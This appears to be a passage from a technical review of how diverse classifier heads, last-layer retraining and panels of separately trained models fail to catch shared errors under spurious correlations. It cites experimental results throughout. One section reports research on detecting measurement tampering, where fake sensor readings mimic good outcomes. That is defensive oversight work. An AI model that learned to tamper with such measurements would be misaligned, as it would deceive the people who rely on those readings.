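Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, built a method on this idea. They started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on versions of Waterbirds in which bird and background matched in 50%, 95% or 100% of the pictures. They then tested each network on pictures with all four combinations of bird and background, and on pictures with a plain grey background. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

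| Training pictures in which bird and background match | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained only on pictures in which bird and background matched, and it relied heavily on the background. When the background was removed, it recognised birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data. Its features therefore represented the type of bird, and its errors came from the weight its head gave to the background. The network may have learned these features from ImageNet, which includes dozens of kinds of bird, before it was trained on Waterbirds.

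Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without this advantage. Each image in their Dominoes data has a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a second digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle below. The bottom half defines the intended label. When the two halves matched in every training image, the networks used only the top half and got 0% in the worst group. The researchers then fitted a linear head to the networks' features, using labelled images in which all combinations were equally common. This head recovered the bottom half with high accuracy for the digits and the clothing, but not for the vehicles, which are much harder to recognise than a 0 or a 1. When just 1% of the training images broke the match, a linear head could recover the bottom half in all three cases, almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

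The features were least reliable when a simple rule was perfectly correlated with a complex intended concept. This exception matters for diverse heads because DivDis and D-BAT address that same situation.

These tests led to a practical method, Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on a small balanced set. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) repeated it on Waterbirds, with backgrounds matching bird type in 95% of training images. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 72.9% to 92.6%, and no group ended below 91%.

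These figures give a rough estimate of $\lambda$, the lowest combined source and target error of any single rule in the class. Suppose the source data contains only matching pictures and the target data contains all four combinations, with the groups equally common in each. The retrained head then has an error of about 4.7% on the source data and 6.4% on the target data, so $\lambda$ is at most about 11% for linear heads on these features. Such a head can therefore nearly express the concept, though perhaps not exactly.

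### Where the features fall short

Other experiments have found features that lose information about a concept. In 2020 work cited by Kirichenko and colleagues, Hermann and Lampinen built synthetic data on which trained networks failed to represent some of the properties that predicted the label. More recently, Khan and Šiljak found in robot experiments that an image encoder had discarded much of the evidence of friction.

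Le and colleagues found a less clear-cut case in medical images. In a collection of skin photographs, nearly half of the benign cases show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To balance the data, they digitally pasted patches onto some malignant images, then retrained the last layer.

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
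| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, real patch | 100% | 95.8% |

Retraining mainly made the head more likely to classify images as malignant, so the rise in accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8% on malignant images without a patch is weak evidence that it found a hidden concept. A fall in accuracy on benign images without a patch offset most of that gain, and the average over the two classes rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. The high scores on patched images are also hard to interpret, because the malignant images had pasted patches and the benign ones had real patches, and a head might be able to tell the two apart.

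Le and colleagues then looked at individual features. Some responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch, and the retrained head did not use many of the patch features. A third group responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when one was present. The retrained head kept some of these mixed features. They could not tell whether the retraining method had selected features poorly or the features lacked a clean version of the concept, and they caution that the heat maps used in this analysis may be inaccurate.

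Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace much of this mixing to averaging across image positions. Many image networks end with a set of grids, each recording how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the image. The network averages each grid into a single number, which becomes a feature. In Dominoes images with a digit above an object, many individual grid positions responded almost entirely to one half of the image. Averaging over all positions combined information from the two halves.

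To measure how far a prediction depends on the object, which is the intended concept here, Chew and Wang replaced one half of the image with the same half of another image and recorded how much the output changed. If replacing the object changes the output by $E_{\text{object}}$ and replacing the digit changes it by $E_{\text{digit}}$, the object's share is

$$\frac{E_{\text{object}}}{E_{\text{object}} + E_{\text{digit}}},$$

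averaged over the images. A share of 100% means that the digit has no effect.

| What they retrained on balanced data | Object's share of the effect |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.9% |
| The last layer | 81.6% |
| The last layer and an additional layer before it | 83.0% |
| The last layer and the final convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| The last layer and a learned weighting in place of the average | 95.2% |

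A network trained on images in which the digit carried no information about the label scored 95.6%. A richer head thus helped very little, while forming the features differently closed nearly the whole gap. This suggests that the features limited performance, not the head class.

The averaged features may still have contained the concept. If one feature equals $u + w$ and another equals $u + 2w$, a linear head can recover $w$ by subtracting the first from the second. Mixing destroys a concept only if every feature mixes the properties in the same proportions, as when the only feature is the single number $r = \alpha u + \beta w$. The network had 512 features, so a head that ignored the digit may have existed even though retraining didn't find it.

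### Why heads can agree when the concept is available

Last-layer retraining works because the new examples break the correlation. Earlier studies had reported gains even when these examples came from the same unbalanced source as the training data, which suggested that retraining might help by itself. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this on two image and two text benchmarks in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Retraining did no better than the original network when the new examples had the same balance of groups as the training data, but much better when the groups were more balanced. The earlier gains came mostly from procedures that balanced the groups indirectly.

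Diverse heads are meant for source data in which the correlation is complete, so users have no labelled examples that break it and must rely on the diversity penalty instead. Without the penalty, heads can agree on the wrong rule even when the features contain the information needed for the right one.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens with linear heads. When a line can separate the classes, ordinary training moves a linear head towards the *max-margin* solution, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in the correct direction. A feature that varies over a wide range needs only a small weight to reach that score, so the solution favours it.

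Take the cows and camels again, with the background $u$ and the animal $w$ each coded as −1 or 1. Suppose the backbone supplies $5u$ and $w$, and that $u = w$ throughout the source data. The max-margin head then computes the score

$$s = \frac{25u + w}{26}.$$

The background has 25 times the influence of the animal, so the head follows the background whenever they conflict. A second head with different starting weights would approach the same solution. The two heads would agree on every target photograph and make the same mistakes, even though the features contain $w$. This is a search failure, and a penalty for agreement could fix it.

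Whitening is a remedy that needs no extra labels. It rescales and recombines the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Holstege and colleagues simulated data in which a misleading feature matched the label 90% of the time and had five times the scale of the intended one. Ordinary training did badly on balanced test data, while whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy as long as there were fewer noise features than training examples. Whitening also improved robustness on standard benchmarks.

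Their theorem suggests that this success depends on the 10% of exceptions. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the label and the misleading attribute, and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance in each of the two features. For large samples with more noise features than examples, the ratio of the intended feature's influence to that of the misleading one after whitening is

$$\frac{1 + \sigma^2 - \rho^2}{\rho\,\sigma^2}.$$

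With $\sigma = 0.1$, as in the simulations, a 90% match ($\rho = 0.8$) gives a ratio of about 46. A 99.5% match gives a ratio of 3, and the ratio approaches 1 as the match approaches 100%. The theorem doesn't cover a perfect match, but the trend implies that whitening would then at most leave neither feature favored over the other. A diversity penalty would still have to separate them.

### Shrinking the features on purpose

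In the experiments so far, researchers took the features as they found them. Rosenfeld and Garg, in their 2023 work on error bounds, also varied how much of the features their critic could use to look for disagreement. Their bound assumes that the critic's score, which they call the *disagreement discrepancy*, is at least as high as the intended concept's would be. If the concept took the critic's place, every disagreement would be an error, and the bound would equal the target error exactly. The version they tested also includes a margin for sampling error,

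$$\sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}},$$

where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of source and target examples and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. With 1,000 examples of each kind and $\delta = 0.01$, the margin is 10.7 percentage points.

The table shows how often the bound held across their image datasets and, in brackets, its average distance from the true error in percentage points. "Aligned features" come from networks trained to make source and target data look alike.

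| What the critic could use | Ordinary features | Aligned features |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 100% (28) | 100% (19) |
| The network's output scores | 98.9% (15) | 75.0% (9) |
| The output scores, without the sampling margin | 75.6% (8) | 41.7% (6) |

As the last row shows, the bound on ordinary features without the sampling margin fell short of the measured error in about a quarter of the tests. Some of those shortfalls must be chance, because both quantities come from finite samples. Still, the 98.9% includes cases in which the margin made up for a critic that scored lower than the true labeling would have. Using target labels, Rosenfeld and Garg established with near certainty that the assumption held in 55.7% of the larger tests with all features and in 25.7% with output scores. The other tests were inconclusive, and Rosenfeld and Garg found no statistical evidence that the assumption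 was ever false on ordinary features.

Aligning source and target features weakens the bound because it reduces the largest possible discrepancy, while the classifier's errors can remain. If a critic has a discrepancy of 0.6, and source and target inputs are equally common, you can guess which data an input came from with 80% accuracy by checking whether the critic and the classifier agree on it. Training that makes source and target features indistinguishable removes such clues, so it also pushes the largest possible discrepancy towards zero. When the bound failed on aligned features, it understated the error by about 5 points on average.

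Removing dimensions from the critic's features comes close to deliberately deleting a concept. Rosenfeld and Garg ranked the directions in feature space by how much the data vary along them and gave the critic only the top quarter, then smaller shares down to 1/128. The error bound ended up too low for a large fraction of the datasets. In the one case they trace step by step, it failed at 1/128. The original classifier and its errors stayed the same throughout, but the reported error fell because the critic could no longer express the disagreements that would have revealed those errors.

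This is measurable false assurance, but the cut is drastic, since keeping 1/128 of a network's 512 features leaves only four. The cut also removes many properties at once, so it doesn't show how easily a backbone could lose one particular concept. Keeping the directions with the most variation preserves those that max-margin heads already favour, which may be why the critic lost the alternatives.

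The amount of disagreement found also depends on the quality of the search. For tasks with more than two labels, Rosenfeld and Garg designed a new loss for training the critic and compared it with D-BAT's. On the same features, training with their loss produced more disagreement on average, a statistically significant difference. So two users with the same network could see different amounts of agreement because one searched less effectively.

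### Pretraining changes what diverse heads find

Benoit and colleagues tested DivDis and D-BAT in 2023, using ten combinations of network design and *pretraining*, the training a network receives before it sees the task. One dataset was a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background matched perfectly in the source data. The table shows some of their results, again as accuracy on the worst group.

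| Network and pretraining | D-BAT, second model | DivDis, best head |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet without labels (MoCo-v2) | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet with labels | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet without labels (MAE) | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet with labels | 57.2% | 22.7% |

The three ResNet-50 rows use the same network design, and both methods update the whole network during training. All three rows therefore have the same hypothesis class and the same set of rules that fit the source labels. Pretraining changed only which of those rules the search reached. By the definitions used here, the low scores without pretraining are search failures, though a user would find them hard to distinguish from a missing concept.

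No pretrained network was best on every task. The vision transformer pretrained with labels did poorly with DivDis on Waterbirds but came first with both methods on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in several visual styles. The network with the highest ImageNet accuracy did worse than others on both tasks, so ImageNet accuracy was not a reliable guide either.

The choice of unlabelled data can also change which network performs best. Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled images fixed and built two sets of unlabelled images for D-BAT. With one set, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% accuracy and a ResNet-18 only 56.7%, close to chance. With the other, the ResNet-18 reached 77.0% and the simple network 55.4%. So if a network design performs poorly on one set of data, that is weak evidence that it cannot express the concept.

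They also measured a kind of agreement that is directly relevant to false assurance. They trained two new networks, with different starting weights, on the labelling that a method had found, and recorded how often the two gave the same labels to unseen images. On Waterbirds, the true labelling scored 0.84 and random labels scored 0.55. Without pretraining, the labellings found by D-BAT and DivDis scored 0.89 and 0.91, although their worst-group accuracies were only 25.3% and 28.9%. With pretraining, worst-group accuracy rose to 59.1% and 81.3%, while the agreement score fell to 0.86 for both.

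New networks thus reproduced the wrong rules more consistently than the right one. The networks in this test had no diversity penalty, so it didn't measure how often diversified heads agree. But it shows that networks can easily learn and reproduce a rule other than the intended one.

### A case in which diversification found the concept

Daniels and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2025 on *measurement tampering*. For example, a camera may show a diamond in a vault because the diamond is there or because someone has tampered with the camera. If the source data contains no tampering, "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" fit every label equally well. In the target data, some of the positive measurements are fake, and the two concepts differ on those examples.

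The researchers tested ACE and DivDis on two text datasets from an existing benchmark, using language models with 350 million and one billion parameters. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best method, which looks for the traces that tampering leaves across several measurements, scored 0.985 on the first dataset and 0.961 on the second. ACE scored within 0.01 of it on the first dataset. On the second, ACE scored lower than the best method but well above the benchmark's other methods. DivDis also beat those other methods on both datasets, but scored lower than ACE.

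A head that ranks real and fake positives this well must compute something close to the intended concept. The models had therefore retained that concept, and training the heads to disagree was enough to recover it without any labels for tampered cases.

ACE got some help from prior knowledge of the task. Nobody tampers when the outcome is truly good, so the two heads should differ only where the correct one outputs "no" and the other outputs "yes". Daniels and colleagues built this constraint into the training objective and also used it to identify the correct head. They set ACE to expect disagreement on at least 10% of the target data, and about 10% of the cases were in fact fake positives. A user who didn't know the rival concept in advance would have less of this knowledge to use.

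The ACE results on Waterbirds give more direct evidence that one trained network can support both concepts, bird and background. On the standard version, where a few source pictures break the match between the two, one head labelled 92.8% of the birds correctly and another labelled 90.7% of the backgrounds correctly.

### Nobody here counted the unanimous errors

Benoit and colleagues measured the accuracy of the best head, not the share of target inputs on which all heads give the same wrong label. None of the studies discussed here counts such shared errors among diversified heads. Gorbett and colleagues measured false claims that pairs of language models both accept, but those models had not been trained to differ.

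The best head's error rate limits how often all the heads can be wrong together, because whenever they are all wrong, the best head is wrong too. On Waterbirds, DivDis's heads could all be wrong on at most 29.5% of any group when the ResNet-50 was pretrained on labels, and on at most 75% without pretraining. The true figures could be far lower, because another head may be right where the best one is wrong.

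If a study reports the accuracy of both models on the same images, we can calculate the minimum share of images that both get wrong. For example, if each model is right on 10% of the images, at most 20% are classified correctly by either model, so both are wrong on at least 80%. Benoit and colleagues report these accuracies for D-BAT on Office-Home, where they trained on product photographs and clip art and tested on real-world photographs.

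| Network and pretraining | First model right | Second model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 10.4% | 9.5% | 80.1% to 89.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet without labels (MoCo-v2) | 25.2% | 27.1% | 47.7% to 72.9% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet with labels | 75.9% | 79.2% | 0% to 20.8% |

In the first two rows, diversification left a large shared error. But Office-Home has 65 labels, so two wrong answers need not be the same. Two models that both misclassify 80% of the photographs might still disagree on most of them, and the user would then have a warning.

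## Do more heads or separately trained models remove the shared error?

Without pretraining, D-BAT's two models were both wrong on at least 80% of the Office-Home photographs. Training more models reduces this shared error only if the extra models learn something the first two could not learn or happened not to learn.

### More heads on the same features

Adding a head does not change the features, the head class or the source labels, so the new head is another rule from the same version space. In Examples A and B, every rule in that space makes the same errors on the target data, so extra heads do not change the shared error.

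More heads can help when the version space contains rules that the first heads missed. In the earlier one-feature example, any threshold between 0 and 1 fits the source labels. Two heads with random thresholds disagree about a target input at 0.1 only 18% of the time. With $N$ heads, the probability that at least two disagree is $1 - 0.9^N - 0.1^N$, which is 88% for 20 heads.

Experiments have found little clear benefit from adding heads or models. Benoit and colleagues took the second-best network for each method and dataset in their comparison and tested whether more hypotheses (heads for DivDis, whole models for D-BAT) would close the gap to the best network. On Waterbirds, DivDis's best head scored 49.4% on the worst group with two heads, 51.7% with three and 48.4% with five. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and the best network reached 70.5% with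 only two heads. DivDis did worse with 64 heads than with a few.

D-BAT scored 57.1% on Waterbirds whether it used two, three, four or five models. It trains its models one after another without changing the earlier ones, so the constant score means that none of the three extra models beat the best of the first two.

These scores describe the best hypothesis, so they don't measure the shared error directly. An extra model could be right exactly where the best one is wrong and still have a lower score overall. But the extra hypotheses didn't help a user who has to pick one.

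### Many diverse rules, none better than chance

Benoit and colleagues also prove that a large and diverse set of hypotheses can be useless. For $n$ target inputs and two labels, they construct $2n-1$ hypotheses that all fit the source data. Any two of them agree on at most half the target inputs, and none labels more than half of them correctly.

This example uses four target photographs and a hypothesis class that contains every possible labelling of individual photographs. A rule in this class can therefore fit all the source labels and still label the four target photographs in any way. The label 0 means "cow" and 1 means "camel".

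| Rule on the four target photographs | Cow on grass | Camel on grass | Cow on sand | Camel on sand | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "cow" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Always "camel" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Opposite of background | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "Camel" if animal and background mismatch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "Camel" if they match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
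| Opposite of animal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The proof starts from a Hadamard code, a list of $2n$ strings of zeros and ones in which any two strings differ in at least half their places. Flipping the same places in every string keeps these differences and can turn one string into the intended labelling. Removing that string leaves $2n-1$ others, which all differ from the intended labelling in at least half their places. In the table, the missing eighth string is the intended labelling, 0101. With 1,024 photographs, the construction gives 2,047 hypotheses.

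This failure is the reverse of the one in Examples A and B. Here the class contains the intended concept, but it also contains so many other labellings that a search guided only by diversity may never find it. The user also gets plenty of warning, because the seven rules include the background rule and its opposite and so never all agree. For the same reason, at least one rule is right on every photograph, so their shared error is zero even though each rule does no better than guessing.

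The proof doesn't imply that training would find such a set. Two hypotheses are often enough in published experiments, so Benoit and colleagues infer that the hypotheses must also be biased towards rules that work on new data. That bias has to come from the network's design and pretraining.

### Models with separate backbones

More heads can't restore a missing feature, so the next option is to vary the features. Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each hypothesis a different architecture and different pretraining. If a second backbone in Example A kept the animal and dropped the background, a head on it would disagree with the first head. Separate backbones can therefore reveal a feature loss that affects only one of them.

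One of their experiments suggests that architecture can make this kind of difference. They chose labelled images that fitted both the true rule and two artificial ones. A fully connected network tends to learn the first artificial rule, and a ResNet-18 tends to learn the second. A user who trained both would probably see them disagree. But in one of the sets of unlabelled images, the first artificial rule was always wrong and the second was wrong half the time. With only two possible labels, networks that had learned these rules exactly would disagree on half the images and give the same wrong label to the other half.

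Separate training can't fix an error that comes from something the models share. If an image is too small to show the object, no backbone can recover it. If friction never varies in the training data, several networks can all learn to ignore it.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found both kinds of loss in language models. They tested 15 models from 12 providers on 305 multiple-choice questions. All 15 missed a question about a government resolution whose text was not in the prompt. Only one correctly answered a question about a 2024 court ruling that the researchers believe was issued too late to be in the models' training data. Another model with the same prompt and similar training data would probably miss these questions too.

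When models answered wrongly, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models with similar ability gave similar answers, but models from the same provider did not necessarily. A user who picks models from different companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

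### How often two models accept the same false claim

The best recent measurements of shared error between separately trained systems come from language models. These models are not heads on a common backbone, and nobody trained them to disagree with each other. But Gorbett and colleagues studied a setup fairly close to heads on separate backbones. They fitted *probes*, linear classifiers that read a model's internal features and label a claim true or false. Each probe is in effect a linear head on its own frozen backbone.

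They define *false agreement* as the share of false claims that both classifiers accept as true. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares that each accepts, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. Then

$$\text{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce. The second is the covariance of the two errors, which adds to the overlap when the classifiers tend to fail on the same claims. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent errors give a false agreement rate of 0.5%, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to about 2.5%. The false agreement rate cannot exceed 5%, the lower of the two error rates.

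The formula also applies to lost features. If each of two backbones has a 10% chance of losing the intended concept, the chance that both lose it is 1% when the losses are independent and 5.5% when their correlation is 0.5.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets: simple factual statements, common misconceptions, yes-or-no questions, inferences from one sentence to another, and film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset. They used mass-mean probes, which classify along the line between the average features of true claims and those of false claims, and logistic probes, which use ordinary logistic regression.

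| Probe and pairing | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean, different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic, same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic, different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation for both types of probe, but false agreement fell by less than a point with mass-mean probes and rose slightly with logistic probes. This is partly because two families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average and appeared only in the mixed pairs. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both pairings, while with mass-mean probes it stayed at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs. When the researchers also matched the models by size, the mass-mean difference was no longer statistically significant.

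The formula shows why the benefit is small. In the mass-mean comparison without the single-model families, the correlation term fell from 4.9% to 3.8%, while the product of the error rates rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. Even if the errors had been independent, about half the false agreement would have remained.

Using more accurate classifiers reduced false agreement more. The rate was 9.1% with the mass-mean probes, compared with 13.3% when the models answered "yes" or "no" directly and were adjusted to say "yes" as often as the probes did. The product term fell from 9.3% to 5.4% with the probes, while the correlation term barely changed.

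The two probes in each pair had learned from the same labelled claims, which could have made their errors more alike. Gorbett and colleagues therefore refitted them on separate halves of the data. The correlation fell by 0.04 for logistic probes and did not fall for mass-mean probes, and false agreement did not change for either type. The researchers suggest that some claims are hard for every model, for example because they repeat a popular misconception.

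False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the average is a poor guide to any one pair. A user with some labelled target data would do better to measure false agreement than to rely on the models having different makers.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

The same problem limits larger panels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models graded 1,000 items, with an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. Aksu gives a formula for the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary as much as that of $n$ correlated ones:

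$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

For the nine judges this is 2.18, and adding more similar judges would never raise it above 2.6. All nine were right on 290 items and wrong on 51, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one item that all nine got wrong. Even if they gave the same wrong answer on all 51, at least 85% of their unanimous answers were right.

Aksu proves that as similar voters join, the majority's error rate approaches the probability of a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If no such situation exists, the majority's error rate still falls to zero when voters are correlated, but more slowly than when they are independent. In Example A, every mismatched photograph is such a situation, because every head gets it wrong.

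### What contradictions can reveal without labels

Measuring false agreement requires labels, but some of it is detectable without them when two models both accept two opposite claims, as in the earlier pair about 61 and 72. Gorbett and colleagues call the rate of these shared contradictions the *consistency floor* because the rate of false agreement can't be lower.

Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10% and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim, so its answers are consistent and the models don't share a contradiction.

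Judging by the answers alone, false agreement could be as high as the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim, because any such claim could be the false one. This upper limit is nearly useless in practice because, for probes, its median was between 56% and 99% depending on the dataset, while the median false agreement was at most 15%. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates error rates from patterns of agreement, gave a tighter limit, but for most model pairs on the film reviews this limit was lower than the false agreement measured with labels.

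The share of false agreement that the floor accounts for depends on the classifiers. For the models' direct answers, it was 71% to 98%, partly because the models answered "yes" too readily, and correcting for that reduced it to 30% to 78%. For probes, it was only 5% to 39% on three of the four datasets that had suitable pairs. The probes had trained on both claims in each pair, which encouraged consistent answers, whether right or wrong.

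The floor also depends on each pair containing at least one false claim, since two models can accept two true claims without error. For a larger panel, Gorbett and colleagues propose counting the pairs in which every model accepts both claims, because each such pair proves an error that all the models share.

### When unanimity is strong evidence

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) makes the best case for trusting agreement between separate models. Four models from different developers each attempted the same problems once, without access to each other's work. The table shows how often the panel's most common answer was right, and the results when all four agreed.

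| Problems | Right overall | Unanimous | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (harder competition problems) | 56.7% | 26.7% | 100% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten-option knowledge questions) | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

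Unanimity was a good sign that an answer was correct in every test. The AIME result is striking because the panel was right on little more than half of those problems overall, but the result is based on only 16 unanimous answers. Liu's explanation is that a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that fail independently rarely give the same one.

The contrast between MATH-500 and GPQA is smaller than it looks. Unanimity multiplied the odds of a right answer by about nine on MATH-500 and by nearly six on GPQA, and much of the remaining gap in accuracy comes from the panel's low overall accuracy on GPQA. The panel was also unanimous on only 26 GPQA answers, so the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is wide, from about 56% to 91%. Unanimous errors can also be a problem in mathematics, since the panel made few errors on GSM8K but was unanimous in about half of them.

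Liu examined the six unanimous errors on GPQA. In two of them the models were right, and the grading program had failed to recognise the form of their answer. Counting those as correct raises the unanimous accuracy to 85%. In the other four, the models had made the same choice about how to read or solve the problem:

- They gave an enthalpy of formation as 1,900 kJ per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity as 11.44 kJ per gram.
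- They linked an absorption line to the usual hydrogen signal, while the key named cold atomic gas between the stars.
- They counted 2,500 revolutions in a particle accelerator instead of 3,536, after setting up the calculation in the same way.
- They identified a chemical product but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

The enthalpy case resembles the problem of learning the intended concept. The models' answer was correct under a common convention, but it wasn't what the question setter wanted. Because the models had learned the same convention, their agreement could not reveal the difference.

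Using separate models sometimes improved accuracy more than sampling one model repeatedly. On AIME 2024, a majority vote over 32 answers from a single model was right on 13 of the 30 problems, while using one answer from each of four models got 21 right. The correlation between errors averaged 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models in the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. When Liu compared panels whose members were equally accurate, mixing models still gained 12 to 17 points on AIME 2024, but almost nothing on AIME 2025 or GPQA.

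Liu also derives a formula for the probability that all $M$ models give the same wrong answer:

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

Here $a$ is the models' average accuracy, $\rho$ the correlation between their errors, and $s$ the chance that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer. A version that allows for several popular wrong answers predicted the rate of unanimous errors to within about one percentage point on average across seven sets of problems.

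When there are only two labels, such as "cow" and "camel", classifiers that are wrong about the same input must give the same wrong answer, so $s = 1$. The next table applies the formula to such classifiers when each is right 80% of the time.

| Classifiers | Error correlation | Unanimous and wrong | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.16% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 0.47 | 6.4% | 91% |
| 8 | 0 | 0.0003% | over 99.99% |
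| 8 | 0.47 | 3.5% | 94% |

If the classifiers' errors are independent, agreement among four is strong evidence and agreement among eight is close to proof. At the correlation Liu measured between models from different families, doubling the number of classifiers removes less than half of the unanimous errors. Heads that all compute the same rule have a correlation of 1, so the formula gives $1-a$ for any number of heads, which is 50% in Example A.

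For any correlation below 1, the formula predicts that unanimous errors will eventually disappear as the panel grows, because it assumes that every model has some chance of being right on every problem. That assumption is false if all the models miss the same property of the inputs. When that property decides the label and the models' shared substitute for it indicates the wrong label, none of them has any chance of being right, so adding more of them doesn't remove the error.

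## How can one check for a concept that no head can express?

Checking for a concept that every head misses requires something the heads don't have, such as labels for inputs they agree on or a second backbone to compare with the first.

### Labelling the agreed region

The most direct check is for people to label some of the inputs on which all heads agree. DivDis tends to skip these inputs because they help little in choosing the best head, but an audit needs them to find unanimous errors. Lee and colleagues also describe labelling a random subset of the target data, though they prefer disputed examples. A random subset can include inputs on which all heads agree, and people can label it before anyone trains the heads.

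Suppose a user labels 300 inputs drawn at random from the agreed region, and the heads are right on all of them. If the true error rate were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% at $p = 0.0099$. The user can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. One error would raise this limit to about 1.6%. With only 30 labels and no errors, the limit would be 9.5%.

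The limit holds only for data like those the user sampled. Suppose the heads classify by background, and 0.5% of the target photographs show an animal against a background typical of another class. A random sample of 300 photographs has a 22% chance of including none of these. The user would then be right to conclude that errors are rare, but the heads would misclassify every photograph in a later batch made up entirely of cows on sand.

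Chang and Zhang prove that the size of such an audit doesn't depend on the number of voters. In their setting, an expert judges only the items that the voters pass on, and can then sample the rest to estimate how many relevant items they missed. For diverse heads, the items already judged correspond to disputed examples that the user has labelled, and the missed items correspond to unanimous errors. If the disputed examples make up a share $a$ of the target set, a random sample of $n$ of the others estimates the share of unanimous errors in the whole set to within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once

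$$n \ge \frac{(1-a)^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

For 1,000 items with $a = 0.2$, an accuracy of five percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula requires 473 labels. The formula is conservative, and Chang and Zhang report that an exact calculation needs only 192. It doesn't include the number of voters because their answers fix the set of inputs they agree on, and the accuracy of a random sample from that set doesn't depend on how many voters produced it. The labels have to stay out of training, so a user who retrains the heads on the errors found in an audit needs a fresh sample to measure the remaining errors.

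Two checks need no new labels. Pairs of inputs with opposite labels can expose contradictions that the heads share, but Gorbett and colleagues showed that these pairs miss shared errors that are consistent. Lee and colleagues also suggest choosing between heads using heat maps of the image regions that influence each one. If the maps show every head relying on the sand, the user has a warning, but the maps can be inaccurate.

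### Can any head learn the concept?

An audit can show that the heads are wrong without showing why. To test directly whether a head can express the intended concept, a user can train a new one, as in the retraining experiments on Waterbirds, using examples labelled with that concept and including mismatched cases such as cows on sand. If the new head does well on new source and target examples, the concept is expressible, or nearly so, and any wrong agreement among the original heads was a search failure. The user has to know which rivals to include, so the test cannot rule out a confusion that nobody thought of.

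*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) applied such a test to CLIP, a widely used model that turns images and captions into vectors and matches them by similarity. CLIP is known to confuse "an orange square and a blue triangle" with "a blue square and an orange triangle". The researchers tested whether its image vectors capture the difference by training a linear head for each kind of object to identify that object's colour or other attribute.

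| Test images | CLIP's choice between the right and the swapped caption | Linear heads on the image vectors | Guessing, for the heads |
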